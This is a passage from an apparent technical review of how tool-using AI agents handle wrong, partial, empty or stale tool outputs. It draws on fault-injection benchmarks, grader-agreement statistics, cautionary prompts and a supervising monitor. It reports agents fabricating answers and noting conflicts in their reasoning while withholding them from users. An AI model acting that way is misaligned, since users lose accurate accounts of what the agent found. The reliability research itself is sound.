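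A model's own knowledge can also contradict a tool, as with the broken calculator. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) therefore reports two figures. The adoption rate is the share of corrupted results that end up in the agent's answer. The override rate is the same share, but only for questions the model answers correctly without the tool. In one comparison, models that answered 85 to 94% of questions correctly without the tool adopted the corrupted result on 49 to 60% of the questions they could answer. The override rate suits arithmetic and settled facts, but not stock counts or current prices, because the model has no knowledge of these that it should trust over the tool.

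### Three hard cases

Suppose a supplier's price tool returns $8.40 for a box of filters, but the price rose to $9.10 on Monday. With no date and no second source, the agent can't know that the price is old. A tester can still expect the agent to claim no more than the tool returned, for example by writing "the listed price is $8.40, with no date" instead of "the current price is $8.40". AgentCheck passes an agent on stale data only if it flags uncertainty about time. That rule works well when the tool's response includes a date. Without one, an agent could pass by attaching the same caveat to every price, so the tester also has to count needless warnings on current prices.

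Suppose the agent looks up complaints about the filters and gets `"complaints": []`. This could mean that no one complained or that the search is broken. AgentCheck's rule is that an agent should treat a silently empty result as missing information, not as a finding that nothing exists. But an agent that reports "no complaints" would be right if the search worked. To make the test fair, the tester has to include a clue that the search failed, such as three recent refunds with the reason "torn filter".

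**An odd-looking value can be true.** The warehouse count jumps from 18 to 1,800 because the shop has bought a competitor's stock. An agent that checks this figure and then accepts it has done well, but one that refuses to use it has made a mistake. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents falsely reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had succeeded. Their 58.8% detection rate for plausible wrong values is only 32 points above that false-alarm rate.

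### Whether the evidence arrived in time

*SSCBench* sorts runs by whether and when contradicting evidence reached the agent. To count, the evidence must come from a source that is at least as authoritative as the false output and that the fault has not altered. It must concern the same thing at the same point in the task. It must also be enough to refute the false value given what the agent already knows, so a record that is merely relevant doesn't qualify.

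A test case enters the benchmark only if the researchers can show a sequence of ordinary tool calls that reveals the evidence before the agent first uses the affected fact. They then read each run to see whether the evidence appeared in the conversation before that first use, after it, or never. Using the fact includes stating it to the user or passing it to another tool. An agent "adopts" the fault if it treats the false value as true at least once.

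The tasks come from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and cover a shop and an airline. The researchers created 120 cases, 30 for each of four faults. They tested two DeepSeek models, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, and gave a model a corrupted task only after it had solved the clean version. This produced 1,191 runs, and the fault took effect in all but two. The main analysis uses the first run for each case and model:

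| Fault | Where the contradicting evidence is | Evidence before / after / never | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A return flight's date moves earlier | In the same response, which gives the outbound flight | 149 / 0 / 0 | 149 of 149 |
| A payment's category changes | In the same response, which gives the payment's identifier | 150 / 0 / 0 | 89 of 150 |
| An ordered item gets a different option | In the product record, once the agent has matched it to the item | 40 / 49 / 2 | 47 of 58 |
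| A reservation update fails but returns "success" | In the reservation, if the agent reads it again | 57 / 27 / 57 | 101 of 141 |

The adoption count for ordered items covers fewer runs because the researchers set aside control cases and runs they couldn't score.

The failed reservation update shows why it matters to sort runs by when the contradicting evidence appeared. Agents adopted the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs (72%), but that figure overstates how often they ignored contradicting evidence. The unchanged reservation was visible in time in only 57 runs, and agents adopted the false confirmation in 17 of those (30%). In the other 84 runs, where the evidence came late or never, they adopted it every time.

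Two models with the same score can also fail differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the false confirmation in every run. DeepSeek never reread the reservation, while Terra usually reread it after already relying on the update. GPT-5.6 Luna always checked in time and adopted the false confirmation only once.

Failing to look still counts against the agent, because every case in the benchmark gives it a way to look. But it calls for a different fix, such as a rule to read a record back after changing it. Whether an agent looks also depends on the cues it gets. When the researchers removed a cue to read the reservation back, the number of runs in which agents did so fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and adoption rose from 76 to all 115. Chance also affects the results. Of the 89 combinations of case and model that the researchers ran more than once, 11 changed category between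 runs.

Fault-injection studies usually publish a single adoption rate, which shows that false values spread. It doesn't show that agents disregard evidence unless the study also reports how many runs had that evidence in time. Agents can also miss an error when they have the evidence in time. Every agent accepted the impossible return date, although the outbound flight was in the same response. The comparison between early and late evidence doesn't show cause, since an agent that checks early may be more careful in other ways.

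Seeing the evidence late can still help. In 26 of the 27 runs where agents reread the reservation too late, they had stopped endorsing the false confirmation by the end. In 14 of the 17 runs where agents adopted the false confirmation despite seeing the evidence first, they still endorsed it at the end. *SSCBench* recommends reporting separately whether an agent avoided an error, whether it later changed its mind, and whether it undid any damage. Even if the agent later changes its mind, a customer who was told that the flight is changed may already have left for the airport.

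### Why RITE has no stale values

Zhang and colleagues left stale values out of RITE because the agent's recorded history contains no earlier readings or dated evidence that would let it recognise one.

If an error counted whenever the agent could look up the correct value, stale values would have qualified, because calling the affected tool again in RITE returns it. Zhang and colleagues also require the agent to have a reason for doubt, such as a tool labeling a football fan a blockchain enthusiast. But some of the errors they kept are less obvious. An average viewing time that moves into the next valid range looks no more suspicious than last month's average would.

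The stricter standard still seems right for assigning blame. If agents had to repeat every unremarkable call, they would make twice as many, and a test that penalized them for not doing so would measure their policy on double-checking more than their attention. Because RITE leaves out stale values, its scores don't measure whether agents notice old data. Testing that requires a date, as in AgentCheck's population example, or an earlier reading that the agent has seen.

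### Faults that test nothing

Results can include runs in which the agent never faced a real test, and this can change the scores a lot. In RetryRealistic, the test environment built by Kaynar and colleagues, the planned fault never fired in 118 of 2,100 runs. One fault, meant to shorten a result, fired in 307 runs but changed nothing in 84 of them. Agents gave fabricated answers in 124 of the 324 runs assigned to this fault, or 38%. If all of those answers came from the 223 runs in which the result did get shorter, the rate in those runs was 56%.

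A false value can also reach the agent without changing the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of RITE's 167 false values would change the business conclusion, and it judged that 21 would not. In one case, average viewing times of 64 and 77 seconds are both above the 60-second threshold that matters.

Without clean runs, in which no error is injected, a tester may mistake a broken agent for a robust one. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong in 95.4% of runs assigned a changed argument in the first tool call and 94.9% of clean runs. The model executed no tool in 165 of the 175 runs assigned the change, so there was rarely a call to alter. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, the model was counted as rejecting 95% of the injected errors. Two other models had no clean runs, so the study left them out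 of its estimate of the fault's effect.

A test of a detector can also mislead if the testers choose faults that the detector is bound to catch. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that extracts values from datasheets and has two rules that flag a run if the agent skipped certain tools. The researchers planted 50 failures by withholding those tools, and the rules caught all 50. They acknowledge that this result follows from the design and doesn't extend to silent failures in general.

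It is better to test on faults that weren't chosen to suit the detector. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) used faults copied from real production incidents, without regard to what its detector could express. The detector flagged about 46% of them. It caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. Dip and colleagues froze their method before writing six new types of fault. The method cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% on the faults it was designed for, but only from 61.1% to 24.5% on the new ones, which they ran through the checking code without a model.

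### Noticing, re-querying and succeeding

Zhang and colleagues record separately whether an agent noticed the error, whether it called the affected tool again, and whether its final answer solves the user's problem. They count an agent as having noticed only if its reasoning names a related anomaly and it then takes a remedial step.

These scores often disagree. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), an audit of the detectors that label agents' behaviour, cites an experiment by Mittal in which most runs recovered from a corrupted tool output, often without acknowledging the error. The reverse happened in the RITE run with the shifted live-stream times. The agent called the tool again, got the correct times and used them to fetch the viewers' comments. It then replaced the correct times with a ten-minute window it had made up, and picked the wrong comment.

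Grading the final answer only as right or wrong also hides the difference between a wrong answer and an abstention. Kaynar and colleagues use three grades: correct, fabricated and honest failure. Dip and colleagues use nearly the same ones: correct, wrong and unknown. In the truncated stock example, the tool result lists the shop's 8 boxes but not the warehouse's 18. An answer of 26 is correct, an answer of 8 is wrong, and "There are 8 in the shop, but I couldn't get the warehouse count" is an abstention. The abstention means the owner has to make a phone call, whereas the wrong answer leads to an unnecessary order. An agent that always abstained would never be wrong, so testers also need the percentage of answers in each grade for the clean runs.

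### How far to trust the grader

A program can compare a number with the truth, but free text needs a person or a language model acting as judge. To find out whether a judge is reliable, researchers compare its verdicts with someone else's. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because two graders who pass almost everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

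Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against human annotators on 100 runs. By majority vote, the annotators considered 89 runs successful, while the judge passed 69. The two agreed on 76. Graders who passed runs at random at those rates would agree on 0.89 × 0.69 + 0.11 × 0.31 of them, so *p*ₑ is about 0.648. Kappa is then (0.760 − 0.648) / (1 − 0.648), or about 0.32, which indicates much weaker agreement than the raw 76% suggests. In 22 of the 24 disagreements, the judge rejected answers that the annotators accepted. Kappa was higher, at 0.74, for whether an agent had noticed the error.

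Language-model judges can agree much more often when they grade an agent's answer than when they classify its behaviour. Kaynar and colleagues first had two language models sort 216 runs by behaviour, with labels such as "retry loop" and "drift", and the models agreed on 67% of them (kappa 0.58). When the same models graded the final answers against the known truth with the three grades above, they agreed on 94% (kappa 0.91). Deciding whether an agent drifted from its goal requires interpreting the whole run, while its answer can be compared directly with $48,750.

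Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, three annotators reached a multi-rater kappa of 0.88, but their reference texts described the tasks without giving the answers. A program that recomputed the true tool outputs disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18 runs. A review of the evidence found that the program was right on 16 of them and that the other two were unclear. The choice of grader also changed the main finding. One wrong argument raised the error rate by 22.0 percentage points when the program graded the runs, but by only 2.5 points when a panel of three language models did.

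In *SSCBench*, one language-model judge could often tell that something in a run was wrong, but not whether the agent had relied on it. Given a description of the fault and of the evidence against it, the judge wrongly reported that the agent had fallen for the fault in 16 of 20 runs where the agent had resisted it, but in only 5 of 32 clean runs.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose the shop's developer adds a rule that the agent must compare each stock count with the delivery records. The developer then runs the old and new agents on the same 100 corrupted tasks, with these invented results:

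| | New agent right | New agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old agent right** | 40 | 2 |
| **Old agent wrong** | 17 | 41 |

The number of correct answers rises from 42 to 57. The 81 tasks with the same outcome for both agents don't help to decide which is better. Among the other 19, the rule rescued 17 and harmed 2. If the rule made no difference, each of these 19 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of two or fewer heads in 19 tosses is

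(1 + 19 + 171) / 2¹⁹ = 191 / 524,288 ≈ 0.00036

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a *p*-value of about 0.0007. This is the exact form of McNemar's test. An ordinary comparison of 42% with 57%, as if the two agents had faced different tasks, would give about 0.03. It is less sensitive because it doesn't account for some tasks being hard for both agents.

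A small *p*-value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the rule is good enough, since the new agent still fails 43 tasks. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent, so ten tasks repeated ten times would provide less evidence than 100 different ones. The developer still has to repeat the comparison on clean tasks, where the rule might cause false alarms.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* applies the same test to 1,085 pairs of clean and corrupted runs. The agent was wrong only in the corrupted run in 286 pairs, and only in the clean run in 47. A wrong argument is unlikely to help an agent, so those 47 pairs probably reflect chance variation between runs. The same study found that two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini, set to choose its most likely output, received different grades on about 15% of tasks. One clean run per task is therefore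 a noisy baseline, and several would be better.

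## What agents do with a wrong output, and whether telling them to be careful helps

Agents usually miss tool errors they could have discovered, and when they suspect one, they often use the bad value anyway. A general instruction to be careful raises their suspicion much more than it improves their answers, and it helps least when the bad result looks normal.

### One decision point in three versions

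Zhang and colleagues built RITE, an e-commerce benchmark in which every agent meets the same error at the same point, after seeing the same information. They started with nine workflows already in use on an industrial platform, for jobs such as recommending products or summarising a live-streamed sales session. They ran these on inputs from production logs, recorded every tool call and result, and chose 167 intermediate values that later steps depended on.

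Each value became a test. The agent receives a user's question and the recording up to the chosen value, laid out as though the agent had done the work itself, and carries on from there for up to 25 steps. In one version of the test the value is correct, in another it is wrong but believable (a silent error), and in a third the agent sees an obvious failure instead (an explicit error). Nothing else differs. An agent that repeats the recorded call to the affected tool gets the true value, so every agent had a way to recover. Ten models each took all 501 tests, with these results from the lowest-scoring model to the highest:

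| Version | Tasks solved | Error noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 72–83% | – |
| Silent error | 28–40% | 21–34% |
| Explicit error | 51–56% | 47–59% |

Silent errors cut success roughly in half. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, falling from 76.5% to 40.3%, and GLM-5.2 did worst, ending at 27.7%. Every model's success rate was 9 to 27 percentage points higher when the error was explicit. Explicit errors still lowered success substantially, even though agents could get the true value by repeating the recorded call. RITE's judge was stricter than the human annotators who checked it, so the true success rates are probably higher, but it applied the same standard to all three versions.

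### Noticing, re-querying and using the corrected value

Agents lost the correct value at three points. The largest loss was at the first, where they noticed the silent error in only about a quarter of runs.

In 57.8% of the runs where an agent noticed the error, the last result it held from the affected tool was still the false one. Agents that noticed the error and called the tool again solved the task 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for those that noticed it but didn't. The agents chose whether to call the tool again, so part of this difference may come from easier cases.

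The agent called the affected tool again in only 147 of the 1,575 usable runs with a silent error. In 87 of them it got the true value, nearly always on the first attempt. In the other 60, the new result matched neither the true value nor the false one. Calls that differ from the recorded ones go to live tools, which may explain some of these mismatches.

Some agents then made new errors with the evidence they had recovered. One, described earlier, replaced correct live-stream times with a window of its own. Another merged two groups of topics although the task told it to choose one. Others used a corrected customer profile but added claims about viewing time that no tool had returned.

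About a third of the runs with a silent error still succeeded, but only 9% included a re-query, so most of the successful agents succeeded without one. Harmless errors don't explain this, because when Zhang and colleagues excluded the 21 values that would not have changed the business conclusion, agents kept 40.8% of their normal success rate, almost the same as the 41.6% they kept overall. Perhaps other tools, or earlier entries in the recording, often held enough information to answer the question.

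In one failed run, GLM-5.2 missed an error in a tool's output and based its recommendations on it. The user had been reading news about the battery maker CATL, but the altered record filed the article under pets and cats instead of finance and stocks. GLM-5.2 took this category and the long reading time as strong evidence of an interest in pets. It then looked up the user's short videos and found comedy and daily life, but nothing about pets. It treated the lack of finance videos as confirmation rather than doubting the record, and recommended canned cat food and cat litter.

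### Which wrong values do the most damage

The results varied a lot with the kind of error:

| What was wrong | Tests | Noticed | Solved | Share of normal success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category too broad or too narrow | 17 | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| Neighbouring category | 20 | 12% | 20% | 29% |
| Number in the next valid range | 32 | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Similar phrase with another meaning | 40 | 23% | 31% | 38% |
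| Wrong attribute of the right item | 35 | 27% | 48% | 56% |
| Near-duplicate of the right item | 23 | 26% | 51% | 61% |

Wrong categories were the hardest to notice and the most damaging. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only in context, as in the cat-food case, whereas an agent can check a number or an identifier against what the tool returns. Agents noticed wrong numbers most often but still solved only 22% of those tasks.

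Agents noticed 26% of errors that came early in a workflow and 12% of those that came late, yet they solved fewer of the tasks with early errors (31% against 40%). Early errors may be easier to spot because the history is still short, but they have more chances to do harm because more of the task remains. Only 13 tests had late errors, so the size of the difference between early and late errors is uncertain.

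### Partial data, empty results and refusals

RITE's agents inherit a history that someone else produced, which might make them more trusting than they would be of their own work. In RetryRealistic, by Kaynar and colleagues, agents do the whole task themselves. Each of the 30 tasks has a second route to the answer in case the first one fails. The researchers tested four agents under nine types of fault, for 2,100 runs with a planned fault, and compared each final answer with the truth:

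| Outcome | DeepSeek-V4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.6% | 62.9% | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| Fabricated | 5.5% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 25.9% |
| Honest failure | 26.9% | 18.1% | 48.4% | 55.2% |

Success rate was not a good guide to honesty here. Haiku was right almost as often as DeepSeek, but when it was not right, it fabricated an answer about half the time, compared with about one time in six for DeepSeek.

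Fabrication rates varied widely with the type of fault. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs where a tool was supposed to return partial data, such as half the rows of a sales table. That figure includes the runs described earlier in which the fault never took effect. When access to a file was denied, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and admitted failure in 78.1%. The researchers conclude that the fault matters more than the model. By their calculation, fault type accounts for 6.1% of the variation in whether an agent fabricates and the choice of model for 3.8%, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

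Faults differ in many ways besides the data they return, so Kaynar and colleagues ran a further experiment in which they varied only the content of the reply. They kept the same 27 tasks, the same tool call and the same persistence, and gave each of the four agents three attempts with each reply:

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, misleading data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
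| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A statement that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The rate of honest failure was about the same with partial data as after a refusal, but with partial data agents gave fewer correct answers and more fabricated ones. This is presumably because agents that got a refusal looked for the second route, while agents that got half a table had no reason to. DeepSeek fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a refusal, while the smallest Llama model fabricated about as often either way (37% and 33%). These results are a reason for tools to return an error when only some of the data is available.

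The researchers call the underlying behaviour "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts bad data the first time it sees it and builds an answer on it. The evidence points away from another explanation they considered, that agents retry until they run short of steps and then invent something. Among runs with visible, persistent failures, agents that retried the call three or more times fabricated 7.0% of the time, compared with 20.7% for those that retried once or not at all. When partial or malformed data arrived, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Too few agents repeated it more often to show whether doing so helps, and with this kind of fault a repeated call would have returned equally bad data.

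### Silent and explicit errors in longer tasks

ToolMaze, by Zhu and colleagues, has 400 tasks, which range from a fixed chain of tools to branching plans of up to 15 calls. Nine models attempted each task once without a fault and once under each of the benchmark's four kinds of fault. The researchers measured how often an agent that met a fault dealt with it correctly. Depending on the case, that meant retrying, switching to another tool, or stopping and reporting the problem if nothing else would work. These are the averages when the prompt warned the agents that tools might fail:

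| | Explicit error | Silent error |
|---|---|---|
| Fault clears on a second call | 81% | 28% |
| Fault persists | 38% | 18% |

Repeating the call would have fixed every fault in the top row. Agents readily repeated it after an error message but rarely after a wrong value. The gap between the two cases is smaller in the bottom row, where the faults were persistent, because agents struggled with those even when they got an error message. The gap averages 37 percentage points over both rows.

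*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to find the tools they needed among 1,665 retail tools, in tasks that took about 25 turns. It replaced tools on the way to the answer with broken ones, but always left at least one working route. A broken tool might return an error, do a slightly different job, or silently return a useless value, such as "tuna" for a refund's status. The silent failures lowered accuracy most for every model in this comparison.

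In the run logs, agents passed the false value on to a later tool in 42.2% of cases after a silent failure. They never did so after an explicit error, because an error message contains no value to pass on. In the hardest setting, where the researchers mixed all three kinds of broken tool and left only the longest route open, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.90% to 11.36%.

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 gave up in 80.6% of its failures on tasks with broken tools, although it was told in its prompt that every task had a solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash mostly answered with a wrong value from some tool, and Gemini-3.5-Flash mostly kept searching without reaching an answer. Giving up is frustrating for users, but they can at least see that the task isn't done.

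AgentChaos injects faults into the language model's own replies, and the same pattern appears there. Agent systems detected crashes and timeouts and retried, but truncated and empty replies looked valid and passed from step to step. Truncation lowered scores more than any other fault, and attempts to diagnose it from the agent's behaviour were right only 4.3% of the time.

### Doubting a result and using it anyway

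An agent may notice a problem while reasoning and then leave it out of its answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* documents this for 14 models and three tools: a web search, a code executor, and a second language model that summarises documents. When the researchers planted a believable wrong answer, the agents repeated it in 68.0% of cases with the search, 35.5% with the code executor and 40.1% with the summaries, often even though they knew the right answer. For example, all 14 models know without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to the monkey Albert II after reading altered search results.

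Nearly every model ran more code when the executor's results were wrong, a sign that they suspected a problem. The reasoning of two Qwen models, which the researchers could read in full, is more direct evidence. When these models reported the executor's wrong number, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88 to 96% of the time and contained the correct number 64 to 73% of the time. Yet across all models, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a planted error from the search or the executor warned the user. One model, Muse, gave most of those warnings, and without it the share is 1.5%.

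On arithmetic tasks, six models adopted a wrong result from the code executor in 40.2% of cases, but in only 1.8% when the same output was presented as coming from the user. The two conditions also differ in other ways, such as whether the agent can call tools, so trust in the tool may not fully explain the gap. For web searches, the source made little difference.

Other experiments found a similar gap between judging and acting. Agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) kept returning to a source they had explicitly judged useless, even when the researchers showed them a running count of those judgments. *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, recorded what the agent believed before and after each tool call. In 309 cases the agent was initially right and the tool was wrong, and the agent changed to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%).

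### Whether stronger models do better

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models catch more errors. In ToolMaze, larger models got much better at the tasks but only slightly better at recovering from faults. Iannillo and colleagues found no benefit from size in the two models they compared. In RITE, the two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, kept 52% of their normal success under silent errors, against 39% for the eight models with downloadable weights. The closed models had no such lead when the data was correct, so general skill at these tasks doesn't explain the difference.

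*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* also tested four frontier models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, on a subset of its search questions. All four adopted the planted answer about half the time, and they gave up a correct answer of their own in 33 to 40% of cases. The average for the 14 main models was 56%, though on a larger set of questions. Frontier models are probably better at resisting wrong answers, but they are still far from reliable.

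Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, report the opposite trend, with stronger models following a tool's answers more often. Their agent sorted scientific papers by subject using a small prediction program that was often wrong. They tested four sizes of the model Qwen2.5. The smallest could barely call the tool. The version with 1.5 billion parameters gave the same answer as the tool 60% of the time, and those with 3 and 7 billion did so 97% and 98% of the time. The tool also offered a score that flagged its doubtful predictions, but in 83% of queries the largest model made a single call and so did not check the score.

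The largest model followed the prediction tool even when it had a more accurate option. For papers whose neighbours in the citation network mostly shared their subject, looking up those neighbours' subjects gave the right answer 81% of the time, against 71% for the tool.

The trend may not extend far beyond these models, which are tiny by 2026 standards. Nearly all the rise occurs between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and part of it could be because the larger versions use tools more competently. The prompt told the agents to consult tools before answering, which may have encouraged them to accept the tool's output. Two models of similar size from other developers, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, agreed with the tool only 53% and 60% of the time. They were also less accurate than the tool, so disagreeing with it did not help.

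Models can also trust a tool too little. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) audited more than 32,000 cases and found that 40 to 60% of the wrong answers to mathematics problems involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and a tool's result. In more than half of those conflicts, the model went with its own reasoning. Soni's *ToolFailBench* tested 19 models on 1,000 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine, and counted how often a model skipped a tool it needed, ignored a correct result, made up an output or called a tool for no reason. The best model avoided all of these in 86.33% of cases. An agent that distrusted tools more would do better in RITE but might do worse on these tests, so testers need to measure both too much trust and too little.

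The software around the model may matter as much as the model. Iannillo and colleagues saw differences between the three agent frameworks they tested, but they call this evidence only suggestive. AgentChaos states more firmly that an agent system's design determines its robustness, and that five systems rank in the same order with each of four models. Its published scores for one coding benchmark only partly support this. One system, which passes its work through a fixed series of steps, lost 46 to 49 percentage points with every model, far more than the other three systems in that comparison, but the order of those three changes from model to model.

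### Prompts that urge care

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent that tools can be wrong. In 2024, a checklist for a broken calculator worked no better than a one-line warning, and newer prompts also have limited effects.

Zhang and colleagues tested State Checker, an addition to RITE that instructs the model to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and to take an extra step, before using the result, to consider whether it needs checking. They ran three models on 81 of the decision points, with and without the instruction. With it, all three noticed more errors and re-queried more often, and GLM-5.2's re-query rate more than tripled. The gains in solved tasks were much smaller, and Claude Opus 4.8 had none. Getting an agent to look for an error is easier than getting it to repair one, at least when the repair takes several more steps.

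Kaynar and colleagues tried a short instruction to report missing data and never to state a value that didn't come from a tool. In a separate experiment they removed the model's written reasoning, so that it acted at once on each result:

| Setup | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated on partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
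| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |

The honesty instruction worked when the agent knew something had gone wrong. For example, it cut fabrication after a refused file access from 15% to 6%. It didn't help when the data was partial, because an agent that believes it has the whole table isn't being dishonest when it reports the total.

Without written reasoning, agents were right just as often, but in many cases they made up an answer where they would otherwise have admitted failure. Reasoning seems to give a model the chance to note that a result looks incomplete. The agents reasoned by default, so this is more a warning against switching reasoning off to save time or money than a way to improve on the normal results.

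The prompt in ToolMaze produced a much larger improvement. Zhu and colleagues told agents that tools may return unexpected data, and that they should check whether the fields are present, the values reasonable and the types correct. They also told agents to stop and say so if no tool could complete a step. With silent errors that clear on a second call, the prompt raised the share of tasks solved from 6.75% to 43.25% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 5.75% to 27.75% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It changed almost nothing for some other models, such as MiniMax-M2.7, which went from 9.50% to 9.25%.

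The prompt probably did so well partly because it suits the errors in the test. ToolMaze's false results include physically impossible values, contradictions, irrelevant replies and missing fields, and an agent can spot many of these by taking a second look. RITE's wrong categories and RetryRealistic's partial tables would still look fine. Zhu and colleagues also used the warning only in runs with a fault, so their results don't show whether it makes agents reject good data.

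*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* does include that comparison. The researchers tried three instructions on six models. One told the agent to compare each result with what it already knew and with the task's constraints, another to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and another to tell the user about any conflict. In each pair of figures below, the first is how often the agent adopted a wrong result, and the second is its accuracy when the tool was right:

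| Instruction | Web search | Summaries | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

Telling agents to compare results with their own knowledge reduced errors most for searches and summaries, but it also made them reject some correct information. Telling them to verify did not make them reject correct information, and the researchers recommend it as a starting point. The instruction to verify had only a small effect on searches, partly because the researchers write a fixed false answer to each question into the search results, so searching again tends to confirm that answer.

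Labels on the tool's results helped a little too. When the researchers marked search results as having low reliability, agents adopted 70.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 75.4% without a label. Retraining the models didn't do much better. The most effective standard method they tried lowered one model's adoption rate by 4.7 percentage points, but also made it somewhat less accurate on correct results.

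A general warning leaves the agent to decide which result to doubt and how to check it. The cue in the airline tests described earlier pointed the agent to the record it should read again, and agents reread it far less often without the cue. No experiment here compares the two kinds of instruction directly, but a prompt that names a check seems more likely to help than one that only tells the agent to be careful.

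Liu and colleagues told agents to keep exploring, rather than to be suspicious. They did this whenever an agent was about to finish with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five percentage points. This is a weak result given how much help the agents got, since in ordinary use nobody knows that the answer is wrong and can send the agent back.

### Checking the answer against the tool outputs

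Instead of relying on the agent's own caution, Kaynar and colleagues added a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to supervise it. This Monitor does two jobs. Once an error has appeared, it reviews each step and can send the agent a correction, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. It also examines the final answer, mostly with ordinary code:

1. If the answer contains no value to check, the code asks the agent to restate its result.
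2. If the answer is a sum, average or count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and objects if the figures differ.
3. If none of the main values in the answer appears in any tool output, the code objects.
4. If the answer passes these checks, the supervising model judges whether it addresses the question that the user asked.

An objection gives the agent one chance to revise its answer but doesn't block it, so a mistaken objection does limited harm. The researchers settled on code after an early version in which the supervising model judged whether an answer was fabricated. Of that version's 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 were to wrong ones.

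With the Monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. The two Llama models gained most. Claude Haiku fabricated less but also lost 5.7 percentage points of correct answers. Using only the code for the final check gave slightly weaker results, with 54.7% correct and 13.4% fabricated. The supervision added an average of 6.4 model calls per run to an agent that typically took 11 steps.

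The Monitor helped least with partial data, the fault that led to the most fabrication. It lowered the fabrication rate only from 38.3% to 32.1%. With only the code that checks final answers, the rate was 40.7%, no better than without a Monitor. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, because it responds only to visible errors and a shortened table doesn't produce one. Recalculating the total wouldn't catch the mistake in the sales example either, because the rows the agent received do add up to the total it reported. A check would need information from outside the result, such as the number of rows the table should have.

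## Checking whether data is out of date

To decide whether a value is too old, an agent needs the value's date, the current time and the maximum age the task allows. In experiments, agents that had the date and the current time often failed to use them. They did much better when ordinary code compared the two and gave them the result.

### When a value is stale

A value is stale when its age exceeds what the task tolerates. The web has a formal version of this rule, because browsers and other programs keep copies of responses in stores called caches. IETF's *HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111), the internet standard for these copies, calls a response fresh while

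freshness lifetime > current age

The age is the time since the original server generated the response or last confirmed that it still held. The freshness lifetime is how long the server expects the response to stay usable after that. A cache works out the age by adding two figures:

current age = age on arrival + time held since arrival

A cache can take the larger of two estimates as a response's age on arrival. The first is the arrival time minus the date the server put on the response. The second is the age that earlier caches report in the `Age` header, plus the time the request took. If the server gives no lifetime, the HTTP caching standard allows a guess, typically 10% of the time since the data last changed. A price list that last changed 20 days ago would then count as fresh for two days.

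The server sets the lifetime without knowing what anyone will use the data for, so an agent's task needs a limit of its own.

### Three ages of one stock count

Suppose an employee counts 26 boxes of coffee filters at 08:00 and enters the figure in the database. At 09:00 a cache copies the record, with a lifetime of one hour. The agent calls `get_stock` at 09:30, receives the cached copy, does some other work and uses the figure at 10:15. By then the figure has three different ages:

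| Age of | Starts | At 10:15 |
|---|---|---|
| The record | 08:00, when the employee counted | 2 h 15 min |
| The cached copy | 09:00, when the cache copied the record | 1 h 15 min |
| The agent's reading | 09:30, when the agent called the tool | 45 min |

The HTTP formula measures the copy's age from when the server generated the response. The copy was 30 minutes old when the agent received it, and the agent has held it for another 45 minutes, so it is now 75 minutes old and past its one-hour lifetime. The formula leaves out the hour between the box count and 09:00, when the server generated the response.

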